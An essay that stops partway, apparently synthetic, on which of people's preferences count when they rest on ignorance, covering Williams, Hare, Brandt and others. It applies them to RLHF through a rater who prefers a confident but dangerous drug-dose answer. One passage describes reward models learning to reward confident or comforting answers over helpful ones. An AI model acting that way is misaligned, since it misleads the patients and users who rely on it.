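# Uninformed preferences: which of people's preferences an AI should discount

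## Uninformed preferences and the ways of correcting them

An uninformed preference is one that a person would lose or reverse if they learned some relevant fact. Almost everyone has some, since people choose medicines, cars and careers without knowing all the facts that matter. Moral philosophers and economists disagree about how much such preferences should count in judging what would be good for someone else. AI developers face the same question, because a common way to make an AI system helpful is to fit its behaviour to what people choose or approve.

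The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams separated the man's desire to drink gin from his desire to drink what is in the bottle. If the man wants gin for its own sake, that preference is intrinsic. His preference for drinking what is in the bottle is instrumental, because he wants it only as a means to drinking gin. His mistake doesn't affect the intrinsic preference, but it undermines the instrumental one, which depends entirely on the bottle holding gin.

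Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the stuff. He concluded that a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the act would satisfy it. He added that a man who did drink the stuff would be acting rationally relative to his belief. A sensible person can therefore have an uninformed preference.

Ignorance differs slightly from false belief. The man with the bottle has a false belief, whereas somebody with a headache who has never heard of the tablets in the kitchen drawer merely lacks a true one. Williams allowed that a person can have a reason they do not know about, but only where the unknown fact bears fairly closely on what they are doing. When the connection is weaker, we say only that they would have a reason if they knew. He left the boundary open, which is a difficulty for anyone who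 wants to correct preferences. An observer can point to a false belief, but there is no end to the facts a person lacks, and somebody has to decide which of them are relevant. Imagination is a further complication, because a person may know the facts about an outcome but never have pictured living with it, and may drop the desire once they do.

Weakness of will and unusual taste can both look like missing knowledge from the outside. Hendrycks (2024), in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. This smoker already knows about the risk of lung disease. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions a person who devotes a life to counting the blades of grass in a field, at the expense of health and relationships. This person need not be wrong about any fact. Some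 philosophers call such a life irrational because its goal is worthless, but Gabriel regards this conception of rationality as too contested to build on.

In practice the four conditions are hard to tell apart. Williams considered a man who consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health, and observed that we still think he must want to be well at some level. He may, but an observer who dislikes a choice is tempted to assume that the person who made it is missing some fact.

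### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A preference, unlike a desire, is a comparison in which a person ranks one thing above another, with some strength. A stated preference is the ranking a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from a choice, such as a diner ordering salad when steak is also on the menu. An informed preference, which Hendrycks calls "idealized", is the ranking the person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. His example is someone who says they like healthy food and never eats it, but would eat it if fully aware of the costs and benefits. That person's stated and informed preferences agree, but their revealed preference differs from both.

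The preferences people state often differ from those their choices reveal, and researchers have begun to test which are more useful to an AI. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions describing how they liked to choose. An AI model correctly predicted 74% of the same people's decisions on a new set of lotteries when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given their written instructions. Two observed choices were as informative as the instructions.

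This is useful evidence about how well people put their preferences into words, but it has little bearing on missing knowledge, because the measure of success was what each person went on to choose. If somebody had misread the odds in the same way both times, an AI that reproduced the misreading would have scored full marks. Neither asking people what they want nor watching what they choose exposes this kind of mistake. The man in Williams's example will say that he wants what is in the bottle, and he will also drink it. Hendrycks makes the same point with a used car that turns out to be defective. The buyer did not prefer a faulty car, and the purchase reveals only a preference between the cars as the buyer understood them.

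Gabriel raised three problems for an AI that simply does what people's behaviour reveals they prefer:

- People prefer things that harm them. They may not know the effect, they may be addicted, they may discount the future very steeply, or they may want to hurt themselves.
- People have preferences about how others live, for instance about other people's sexuality, and some preferences are plainly malicious. Counting these automatically could cost the others their freedom or happiness.
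- Preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people whose lives have held little opportunity or hope, and who may want less because they mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for.

Information would correct only some of these preferences. Ignorance is just one of the four sources of self-harm on Gabriel's list. A malicious person may know all the facts about the harm and enjoy it. New information might partly correct adaptive preferences, by changing a person's belief about what they are entitled to but not the modest wants they have formed over a lifetime.

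Gabriel accepted that an AI aligned with informed preferences would avoid many errors, but he named two difficulties. First, the designer has to correct the preferences people are observed to have, so observation alone is no longer enough. Second, if Hume was right, a person with full information and sound reasoning could still want anything, including to harm themselves or others. Hendrycks points out that relying on revealed preferences has a clear advantage, because it avoids guessing what people would have chosen with better information and carries less risk of paternalism.

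### How a rater's mistake reaches an AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train an AI system on people's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three stages. First, people called raters mark which of two answers to the same question they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns from many of these choices to predict which answers raters favour, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. Finally, the developer trains the AI to produce answers that score highly. In the basic procedure, raters don't give reasons for their choices.

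In a hypothetical case, a patient already taking one medicine asks what dose of a second is safe. One answer states a figure with complete confidence. The other gives a range, warns that the dose depends on what else the patient takes, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A rater prefers the confident answer, not knowing that it overlooks a dangerous interaction between the two medicines. If told about the interaction, the rater would switch at once.

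The rater is in the same position as the man with the bottle. The rater wants the patient to get good help, and the confident answer looks like a way to provide it. Another rater might pick the same answer just because they like brisk prose, and would still like the prose after learning about the interaction. The two choices look the same in the data. From enough choices like these, a reward model can learn to give confident answers high scores, and it may do the same for questions about other drugs, or about tax. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

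Facts can change preferences in real cases as well as invented ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that students' educational preferences sometimes rested on inaccurate folk theories. When the researchers corrected the theories, the preferences changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a rater's score expresses any preference at all. In one widely used dataset, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the AI's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer given without holding any view. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical material at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. They selected those cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion can't be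 used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

An uninformed preference is a different fault from an inconsistent one, and consistency checks would not catch it. The rater in the drug case may well choose the confident answer every time, under any wording, and so appear highly reliable.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

How much this matters depends on how heavily researchers rely on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a central concern. Two annotators answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as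 a stand-in for values, and only 9% start from principles instead. In 91% of the papers, the annotators found no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

These percentages are less reliable than they seem. Annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. (That statistic also drops when most answers are the same, as they were here.) Agreement was better on preferences versus principles, at about 86%. The sample is also skewed toward preferences, because three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers citing them are likely to work with preferences. The paper does not claim to be complete.

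The majority is large even with a generous allowance for error. The annotators had to choose between revealed preferences and prescribed principles, with no option for informed preferences, so the count does not show how many of the 94 papers consider correcting what raters say. It does show that the field mostly works with preferences and seldom says what they are supposed to represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and criticise it on several grounds. The problem for uninformed preferences is that if the target is defined as the rater's ranking, the confident answer about the drug dose is the right one to learn, and there is no error to correct.

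### Discounting, replacing and overruling

Suppose the developer finds out that the rater did not know about the interaction. Saying that the rater's preference should not count can mean three things. The developer might discount the preference, giving it less weight than its strength would otherwise warrant. Or the developer might replace it with the preference the rater would have had if informed, which philosophers call idealisation. Idealisation can be very ambitious, as when we ask what the rater would want with full knowledge of pharmacology, or it can be local, changing only the faulty belief and leaving the rest of the rater's outlook alone. The third possibility is overruling, which means stopping a person from acting on a preference, for instance by taking the bottle out of the man's hand.

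A single formula can show discounting and replacement together. It is a device introduced here for illustration and comes from none of the works above:

counted preference = w × actual + (1 − w) × informed

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. Positive numbers represent a preference for the confident answer, and negative numbers a preference for the hedged one. In this example, the rater's actual preference is +6, but it would be −8 if the rater knew about the interaction. Dropping the second term of the formula leaves w × actual, which discounts the preference without replacing it.

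| w | Discounting and replacing | Discounting only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 |
| 0.75 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +3 |
| 0 | −8 | 0 |

Discounting a preference never reverses it. At w = 0.5 the rating still favours the confident answer, only less strongly, and at w = 0 the AI learns nothing from the comparison. Discounting can still change the result when other people have rated the same pair. If a pharmacist rates the pair at −4, the two ratings at full weight add up to +2 and the confident answer wins, but halving the first rater's weight brings the sum to −1 and the hedged answer wins. Replacement can favour the hedged answer even without the pharmacist's rating, once w falls below about 0.57.

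It can do so only because somebody supplied the −8. Nobody can observe what an uninformed person would prefer if informed, so the developer has to estimate it, and a bad estimate records the developer's opinion as the rater's. Discounting requires only a judgement that the rater was in a poor position to know. The formula also assumes, for convenience, that the strengths of actual and informed preferences fit on one scale, which may be false. It doesn't specify who sets w, either. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that informed preferences are the ones to count, would set it to 0, while someone who thinks that preferences count as they are would keep it at 1.

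The formula doesn't include overruling, because overruling concerns what a person may do, not how much their preference counts. A doctor who is sure that a patient's refusal of treatment rests on a mistake can give the refusal no weight in judging what would be best for the patient and still respect it. Conversely, a bartender may give full weight to a customer's wish for another drink but refuse to pour it because the customer is about to drive.

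The drug case can involve both kinds of decision, at different times and about different people. When a developer gives an old comparison less weight, the rater loses some influence over the AI but can still act as they like. When the finished AI withholds a figure from a patient who insists on having it, it interferes with the patient's choice. The man with the bottle is easier to deal with than the rater or the patient, because a bystander can tell him that it is petrol and let him decide what to do. A developer reviewing old comparisons may have no way to contact the people who made them.

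## Hare's rule for preferences held out of ignorance

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that a preference based on ignorance should give way to the one the person would have if they knew the facts. By this rule, the rater who chose the confident answer about the drug dose is treated as having wanted the cautious one. The rule is a small part of the method Hare set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and he never finished working the rule out. He replied to other philosophers' objections in *Hare and Critics* (1988).

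### From moral words to a sum of preferences

Hare began with the word "ought". He thought that anyone who sincerely says a person ought to do something is prescribing the act, and so wants it to happen. He also thought that moral judgements are universal, meaning that a judgement about one situation commits the speaker to the same judgement about any situation exactly like it, whoever is in each role. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, gives the example of someone who says that Fred ought to give money to the charity Oxfam. This speaker must also accept that they themselves ought to give if they were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with Fred's desires and beliefs.

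From these two claims Hare tried to derive preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, added up by strength. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the derivation with a lecturer who would like to cycle to work in the sunshine, a preference of strength +4. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting for him and would rather he drove. John's preference against cycling has strength −3 and Mary's −2. The argument then runs as follows:

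1. The lecturer asks whether he ought to cycle. Because "ought" is universal, his answer must also cover the imagined cases in which he is John or Mary.
2. He imagines being John, and takes on John's character, beliefs and desires as well as John's circumstances. He does the same for Mary.
3. Knowing that he would object to cycling if he were John, he acquires an objection of the same strength, −3, for the case in which he is John. He acquires another of −2 for the case in which he is Mary.
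4. All three preferences are now his own, so he settles the matter as he would settle any conflict among his own wants. The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and he ought to drive.

In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, Munzer (1984) quotes Hare's summary of the result, that we must "pay attention equally to the equal preferences of all those affected".

Rabinowicz raises a serious objection to the final addition, taken partly from the philosopher Ingmar Persson. The lecturer wants to cycle in the actual situation and wants a prompt arrival in the two imaginary ones where he is John or Mary. Cycling satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, since he is not in fact John or Mary, so he has no conflict to settle. Hare could reply that a moral prescription has to be the same in all three situations, which brings the preferences into conflict. This reply works with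 one student, because the lecturer's 4 outweighs John's 3 and the utilitarian total also favours cycling. It fails with two students, because the lecturer's preference for cycling outweighs John's 3 when he extends it to John's place and Mary's 2 when he extends it to hers, but he never weighs it against their combined 5.

Persson's remedy was to have the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. Hare did not adopt it, because he wanted an argument that required no pretending. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, concluded that Hare had relied on an unacknowledged moral intuition that nobody should put their own lesser good ahead of another person's greater good. Nagel thought the intuition respectable but pointed out that some people do not share it.

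These objections weaken Hare's claim to have derived utilitarianism from logic and facts alone. They matter less for his rule about ignorance, because anyone who accepts the intuition still has to decide which preferences to include in the sum.

The important step for that decision is the one in which imagining John's objection gives the lecturer an objection of his own. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named it the Principle of Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it followed from the meaning of "I", since part of thinking of an imagined person as oneself is siding with that person's preferences. As it stands, the principle applies even to preferences that rest on mistakes. If John is impatient only because he wrongly believes that the building closes at noon, the lecturer still acquires the full −3.

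Rabinowicz doubts that people side with every preference they imagine having. Someone who imagines being sadistic does not thereby come to want to cause pain in that situation. LeBon gives a similar example in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, of a liberal who learns that he is about to be brainwashed into favouring racist policies. He can recognise the future racist as himself and still hope that the racist's preferences go unsatisfied. Both examples suggest that some preferences must pass a test before they are added to the sum, and Hare agreed.

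### Preferences now and preferences later

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare temporarily set aside certain preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen lists these as irrational preferences, imprudent ones, and "external" ones, which are about something other than the person's own experiences. Hare believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences, but admitted that he could not work out such a general theory "at the moment". Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it hard to tell whether Hare meant this concession to cover irrational preferences too.

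To deal with imprudence, Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and which time they concern. A now-for-now preference is one a person has now about the present, such as a smoker's wish for a cigarette. A then-for-then preference is one the person will have at a later time about that time, such as the wish for another cigarette that the smoker will have in an hour. A now-for-then preference is one the person has now about a later time, such as a smoker's hope to have the willpower to resist the next craving.

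Hare's requirement of prudence is that we should want, above all else, to satisfy our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, taken together, as fully as possible. We should not satisfy a now-for-then preference at the expense of a then-for-then one. LeBon describes a man who has another drink knowing he will have a dreadful hangover. Suppose his wish for the drink has strength 2 and his wish tomorrow to be free of the hangover will have strength 5. Under Hare's requirement both wishes count at full strength, so he should not have the drink.

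That drinker is weak-willed rather than ignorant, but Hare used the same reasoning for ignorance. The American philosopher Richard Brandt had objected that Hare's argument seemed to need the preferences people would ideally have, while imagining ourselves in their position tells us only their actual ones. Hare replied briefly in *Hare and Critics* that utilitarianism seeks to maximise satisfaction over time for the person affected. If satisfying a present preference would frustrate a greater future preference, the present one is "not prudent or ideal", and the requirement of prudence excludes it. This fits Williams's man with the petrol, because his wish to drink what is in the bottle will soon conflict with a much stronger wish not to be ill.

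One attraction of this answer is that nobody has to guess at a hypothetical preference, because the man will actually have the later one. But prudence covers only cases where people later suffer for their ignorance. Someone who buys a fake painting and dies believing it genuine never has the regret that would outweigh the original wish.

Persson raised the further difficulty that a person's later preferences may rest on worse information than their present ones, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this convincing. Suppose a woman gives a friend her car keys before a party because she does not want to drive home drunk. By midnight she feels fine and wants the keys back. The requirement of prudence favours the midnight preference, but most people would call it prudent to stick to the earlier one.

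Hare could reply that the midnight preference is irrational and so is excluded before any preferences are weighed. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this does not resolve the underlying problem, because whether a desire would persist after someone learned the facts depends on the person who has it. Someone who would lose a desire on learning the facts today might keep it on learning them later, after changing as a person.

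The requirement was never a settled part of Hare's theory. He called it a "simplifying assumption", adopted to avoid Brandt's question of whether a wish held for an hour should count for only 1/720 as much as one held for a month, and later said he could do without it. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that it can easily look ad hoc. The rule about ignorance needs firmer support than this requirement, and Hare looked for that support by testing the preferences directly.

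### The test of facts and logic

Hare stated the test several times in slightly different words, and Rønnow-Rasmussen collects these statements. In a 1976 essay, Hare considered what other people would desire if they were "fully informed and unconfused". In *Moral Thinking*, he gave equally strong preferences equal weight, provided they "survive exposure to logic and the facts". In *Hare and Critics*, he said that he and Brandt agreed about which preferences to consider.

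Brandt called his version of the test "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. A desire is irrational under this test if it would die away when the person confronted it with facts and logic. Hare accepted that some bizarre preferences would survive, and he thought it right to count them equally because they matter to the people who have them. If someone knows the drawbacks and still wants to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass, that preference counts as much as any other by this test.

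Brandt and Hare may have disagreed about intrinsic preferences. Brandt believed that facts could show some of these to be irrational. Suppose a man hates dogs because one bit him as a child, and the hatred would fade if he took in how rarely dogs bite. The hatred would be irrational by Brandt's test, even though the man does not hate dogs as a means to anything. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that Hare would have agreed, citing the end of *Moral Thinking*, where Hare conceded to Hume that there are many "sheer autonomous preferences" which reasoning can only accept as they are.

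The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction between manifest and true preferences, in an essay published alongside Hare's of 1976 in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection edited by Sen and Williams (1982). Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including mistaken ones. True preferences are those the person would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition rules out more than ignorance, because somebody in a rage may know all the facts and still fail to meet it.

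Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy or resentment. Hare's test of facts and logic has no such filter, so a well-informed sadist passes it. Hare had to rely on the victims' stronger or more numerous preferences to outweigh the sadist's. His rule is the most restrained of the three, at least on Rønnow-Rasmussen's reading, because it corrects people's beliefs and reasoning but not their tastes or malice. All three philosophers assume there is a good reason to idealise preferences, and the philosopher David Enoch has since challenged idealisers to supply one.

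The test can change whose preference prevails. For example, neighbours A and B share a tree. A wants to fell it, with strength 5, because she believes its roots are cracking her walls. B likes the shade and opposes felling with strength 3. A surveyor knows that a leaking drain is cracking the walls. If A knew this too, she would still want the tree felled for a little more light, but only with strength 1.

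| Preferences counted | A | B | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as they stand | +5 | −3 | +2 | Fell the tree |
| A informed about the drain | +1 | −3 | −2 | Keep the tree |
| A and B both informed | +1 | 0 | +1 | Fell the tree |

The preferences as they stand favour felling the tree. Hare's rule replaces A's 5 with her informed 1, which reverses the verdict. The 1 is the part of her original preference that didn't depend on her belief about the roots, much as the man's desire for gin didn't depend on his belief about the bottle.

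In the last row, the tree is diseased and will have lost its leaves for good by the spring. B doesn't know this, and if he did, he would not mind losing the tree. The verdict then changes back. Whoever applies the rule has to check everyone's beliefs with equal care, because correcting only one side's beliefs can produce a worse answer than correcting nobody's.

In the formula for discounting and replacing preferences, A's counted preference is 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w. Felling wins if this exceeds B's 3, so w must be above 0.5. Hare sets w at 0. Somebody who only half trusted the surveyor might set it near 0.5, where a slight change in confidence can determine whether the tree is felled.

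### Wrong trains and fake Rembrandts

Hare did not work out the details of irrational preferences, and LeBon tried to do so. LeBon thinks utilitarians should satisfy people's informed preferences rather than the ones their behaviour reveals, and he defends this with a series of cases.

In the clearest example, a man in London is about to board a non-stop express to Swansea. He wants to board only because he thinks the train will take him to Oxford, and a friend on the platform knows it won't. If we judge by behaviour alone, the man has an overriding preference to board, and a utilitarian friend would let him. LeBon says that the friend should try to stop him, and that a theory is bad if it implies we should leave him on the wrong train.

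The case supports giving no weight to the man's preference for the train. It gives weaker support to stopping him, because the friend could shout that the train is going to Swansea. The case is harder if the doors are closing and there's no time to explain.

LeBon also argues that missing facts can undermine intrinsic preferences. He imagines someone who loves Rembrandt's paintings for themselves, not as investments or status symbols, and who wants a picture coming up for auction without knowing it is a fake. LeBon calls this preference intrinsic because the buyer does not want the picture as a means to anything else. But the buyer wants it because they believe Rembrandt painted it, and that belief is false.

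This usefully corrects the simple view that facts can affect only preferences for means. But the example doesn't show that learning facts could make the buyer stop loving Rembrandt. The buyer would drop the fake because they still love Rembrandt. Hare could accept LeBon's verdict and still think that some preferences can't be changed by reasoning.

A child who doesn't want to go to school may know what school is like but not what they will want at twenty. LeBon thinks that in most cases children would prescribe going to school if they knew what they would later want. He adds that parents generally care more about satisfying their children's informed preferences than their actual ones. Applying this model to adults is risky because few people can predict what another adult will want in fifteen years, whereas parents can usually predict that a child will one day want to be able to read.

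LeBon's kleptomaniac is different again, because the kleptomaniac is not missing any fact. The kleptomaniac wants to steal and does steal, but does not want to have this desire. LeBon considers counting what people judge to be best over what they are driven to do, but sees a problem, because these judgements vary with mood. Someone may sincerely value food most when hungry and art most an hour later, and there is no better reason to call one mood normal than the other. He leaves the case open. A rule about ignorance does not cover it, and it depends on which desires people want to have.

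Hare's rule also does not fully cover the modest wants of people who have had few opportunities. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, holds that someone judging such a case can be required to give these people's interests more weight than they themselves do. They lack evaluative information about their own worth, which Hare's test of facts may not supply.

### Taking one's own knowledge along

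The surveyor has to imagine being A, and it is not obvious whether he should keep his knowledge of the drain when he does. If he sets it aside, he imagines being a woman who believes a tree is cracking her walls, and he acquires her preference at its full strength of 5. If he keeps it, he acquires a preference of strength 1. Hare's rule requires a strength of 1, but Hare's instructions for imagining being another person seem to produce a strength of 5.

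Hajdin rejects the suggestion that, when we put ourselves in other people's shoes, we should leave our preferences behind but may bring any knowledge we have. If we could always bring our knowledge, he says, Hare's method would be "incapable of giving us any plausible precepts on how to deal with people's ignorance".

This objection is serious because we have to know what it is like to be ignorant in order to treat ignorant people well. In the tree example, A lies awake at night worrying about her walls. If the surveyor imagines being in her position but with his own knowledge, he pictures someone who sleeps soundly. He then misses her worry, which is the best reason to telephone her straight away.

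The philosopher Harry Silverstein had earlier raised a similar puzzle about promises to the dying. Someone makes a promise to a dying man without intending to keep it. If the promiser imagines being the dying man and knowing about the deception, he misrepresents the case, because the man doesn't know about it. If the promiser imagines not knowing, Silverstein thought, he leaves out the deception. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that a complete description of the case includes the man's ignorance, so the promiser should imagine being the man and not knowing.

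If this is right, the surveyor should set aside his own knowledge while he imagines being A. But then the derivation produces her actual preference, so Hare's rule does not follow from it. This objection is close to Brandt's complaint that Hare needed ideal preferences. Hare replied that he lacked the space to deal with that complaint fully.

Other parts of Hare's theory allow a repair that he did not propose in his reply. The surveyor could first imagine being A with all her false beliefs, and so acquire a wish of his own, of strength 5, to fell the tree if he were in her place. He would use his own knowledge only afterwards, when deciding what to do. Hare thought that people who want to be rational should expose their own preferences to the facts, and the surveyor knows that the roots would be just as harmless if he were A. His wish would therefore drop to 1, but he would still understand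 her sleepless nights.

Hajdin would probably object to the repair because, by Rønnow-Rasmussen's account, he thinks Hare's method forbids judging from a mixture of one's own viewpoint and the other person's. Daskal accepts Brandt's test within Brandt's own theory but is uneasy about combining it with conditional reflection, as the repair does. Still, some mixture seems unavoidable, because without one Rabinowicz's sadist would get full support from everyone who accurately imagined being a sadist.

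But Hare can then no longer present the rule as a consequence of understanding other people's preferences. It becomes a separate principle, that a wish acquired from someone else must pass the same test as a wish of one's own. The principle is plausible, but a person could understand A perfectly and reject it.

### Wishes about other people's lives

Hajdin raised the matter of knowledge to solve a different problem, that of external preferences, which are preferences about things outside the person's own experience. Examples are a dying person's wish to be buried in a particular place, the wish that strangers not suffer, and the wish that other people not have homosexual relationships, even ones the objector never hears about.

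Counting wishes of the last kind seems wrong to most people. Sen and Williams describe a man who would rather not read a certain book but wants even more for a certain woman not to read it. They deny that the strength of his second wish makes it morally more important than the first. Hare shared this discomfort and provisionally left external preferences out, though he did not think his argument justified doing so. By his own account, the basic theory seemed to require him to include all preferences.

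Gibbard argued that, if external preferences count, two fully rational people may reach different moral conclusions, which Hare had claimed was impossible. Leaving them out would weaken Hare's explanation of why we should keep promises to the dying. It would also undo his answer to the "fanatic", his name for someone who clings to an ideal however much it harms other people. Hare had answered that the fanatic's ideal should be counted along with everyone else's preferences, which would outweigh it. He could not give that answer if the ideal was excluded.

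Hajdin thought that careful imagining would remove the problem. Suppose a man objects to homosexual acts that he will never learn about. His life is the same for him whether or not the acts take place, so imagining his preference frustrated is the same as imagining it satisfied. The two differ only if the person imagining them brings in their own knowledge of the acts, and without that knowledge the objection has no weight.

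Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that this confuses a frustrated preference with the feeling of frustration. Hare's method gives weight to the preference itself, so a person who imagines having it should acquire a matching one, whether or not it is felt. This reply is faithful to Hare but doesn't solve the problem for him.

Hajdin's other suggestion is more useful for preferences held out of ignorance. He thinks that many preferences that look external are really about the holder's own experience. A man who says he objects to homosexuality may want to live in a familiar kind of social order and half believe that homosexuality threatens it. If so, his objection is instrumental and rests on a factual belief, so Hare's ordinary test can handle it. If he knew that his social order was safe and still objected, his objection would pass the test.

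Leaving out external preferences creates a problem in one of LeBon's cases. The wish to own a real Rembrandt, and not just a painting that seems like one, is about something other than the owner's experience, so it is external by Hare's definition. If external preferences don't count, then the contented owner's interest in having a genuine picture, which was the reason for correcting the mistake at the auction, doesn't count either.

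### People who never learn the facts

Hare's test depends on what someone would want if informed, but some people will never be informed. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports an example from the philosopher Peter Sandøe, about people in Denmark who refuse to give blood because they are afraid of catching AIDS. Sandøe was convinced that they would drop this objection if they understood how clinics collect blood, but he thought that some of them would never take in the facts. Giving these people what they would want if they were rational may be pointless or even harm them.

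Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees that in at least some such cases it would be wrong to set aside a real preference in favour of a theoretical one. He finds nothing in Hare's replies that settles what Hare would have said.

Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate a frightened person's objection to giving blood from their wish not to be terrified. The objection fails the test because it rests on a false belief, but the wish passes because nobody wants terror, however much they know about blood donation. A utilitarian who follows Hare can therefore ignore the objection and count the wish at full strength. When the person can't be reassured, the wish may be strong enough to settle whether they should give blood, and the practical result will often be the same as if the objection had counted. The distinction still affects what one should do beforehand. It is worth a great deal of effort to reassure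 a frightened donor, but there is little point in arguing with somebody who simply dislikes needles.

The test also demands more knowledge than anybody has. Hare imagined a perfect moral thinker, the archangel, who could work out what each person would want if they had all the facts. Human beings can't do this, because there are always more facts to learn, and Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that they can't follow Hare's rule as it stands. He proposes that we instead attend to the desires we have reason to believe another person would still have if they made full use of our own well-supported beliefs.

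His example is a man who wants to spend the winter in the south of Sweden only because he hopes to go cross-country skiing. Anyone who knows that it seldom snows there can conclude that he should give up the plan. This local correction requires knowing one relevant fact and the man's purpose, but it doesn't require imagining him as all-knowing.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, not Hare, proposed this substitute. It makes the rule usable, but the standard becomes whatever the person judging happens to believe. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that the other person's beliefs will sometimes be better founded, as when the skier has heard about a new indoor slope. He also observes that people tend to regard their moral opponents as irrational, so those most eager to apply the rule may be the least fit to do so.

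### Everyday principles and the restraint on overriding people

In the passages on irrational preferences that Rønnow-Rasmussen assembles from *Moral Thinking* and *Hare and Critics*, Hare makes no exception for choices that are a person's own to make, though one would have been natural. In each passage, a preference counts only if it would survive knowledge of the facts. Hare's "autonomous preferences" are those that remain after reasoning. Counting only these preferences protects the well-informed grass-counter but not A, who is mistaken about the roots.

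A utilitarian can still protect some mistaken choices without making an exception to the rule. Apart from her wishes about the tree, A may want to decide for herself what happens in her garden. If she would still want this after hearing about the drain, the preference passes Hare's test and is included in the sum. Her informed preference for felling has strength 1 and B's objection has strength 3, so a wish to decide with any strength above 2 would restore the original verdict. Under this reconstruction of how the rule applies, people who care less about deciding for themselves get less protection.

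The two levels of moral thinking in Hare's theory provide a more general restraint. At the critical level, a person works out the sum of preferences from the facts. At the intuitive level, where Hare thought we should spend most of our time, people follow simple principles such as telling the truth and keeping promises. Munzer explains that Hare wanted these principles to be easy to learn and hard to bend to one's own purposes. People who calculate afresh each time face what Hare called "constant temptation to special pleading". People use critical thinking to select the principles whose general acceptance brings people's actions closest to what they would do if they could always think critically.

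Hare made this argument for everyday principles in general, and extending it to ignorant preferences is again a reconstruction. Take the principle that we should not override people in their own affairs merely because those people seem mistaken. Suppose an official overrides people in 100 cases, and they really were mistaken in 60 of them. Each correct intervention produces a gain of 2, and each wrong one a loss of 4, because people resent interference and lose what they really wanted. The gains total 120 and the losses 160, so the official would have done better to follow the principle and leave everybody alone, even though most of the interventions were correct.

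Hare might have liked the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he disliked giving and receiving presents because he thought the recipient knows best what he wants.

The principle limits overruling people's preferences but not discounting them, and other principles can outweigh it. LeBon explains that Hare called for critical thinking when everyday principles conflict or a situation is new. A bystander who sees a man about to drink a glass of petrol has one principle against interfering and another in favour of preventing serious injury. A little critical thinking shows that preventing the injury should take priority.

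For a utilitarian like Hare, whether an official should intervene depends on how often the official is right and on the size of the gains and losses. With the same gains and losses, an official who was right more than two times in three would do more good than harm by intervening. Hare's case for restraint therefore rests on the fallibility of those who would override a preference, and the archangel, who makes no mistakes, would not need the principle. Sen and Williams object that utilitarianism neglects a person's autonomy because it values autonomy only for its effects on utility. Other philosophers have defended autonomy on grounds that do not depend on how often the interfering party is right.

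## Letting people's own higher-order preferences decide what to correct

Hare applied his test of facts and logic to everyone, whether or not they accepted it. Higher-order idealisation instead lets people's own higher-order preferences decide which corrections to their other preferences are legitimate. Higher-order preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, or about how one forms and corrects them. For example, many people want their views about medicines to follow the evidence, a smoker may want to lose the craving for cigarettes, and a believer may want nobody to argue them out of their faith.

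If asked beforehand, the rater who chose the confident answer about the drug dose would probably have said to ignore any choice that overlooked a dangerous interaction. A developer who discounts the rating is then doing what the rater wants, so it is hard to call the correction paternalistic. Williams left open how to decide which of the countless facts a person lacks are relevant. This approach suggests that they are the ones the person would want to take into account.

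### Wanting to want something

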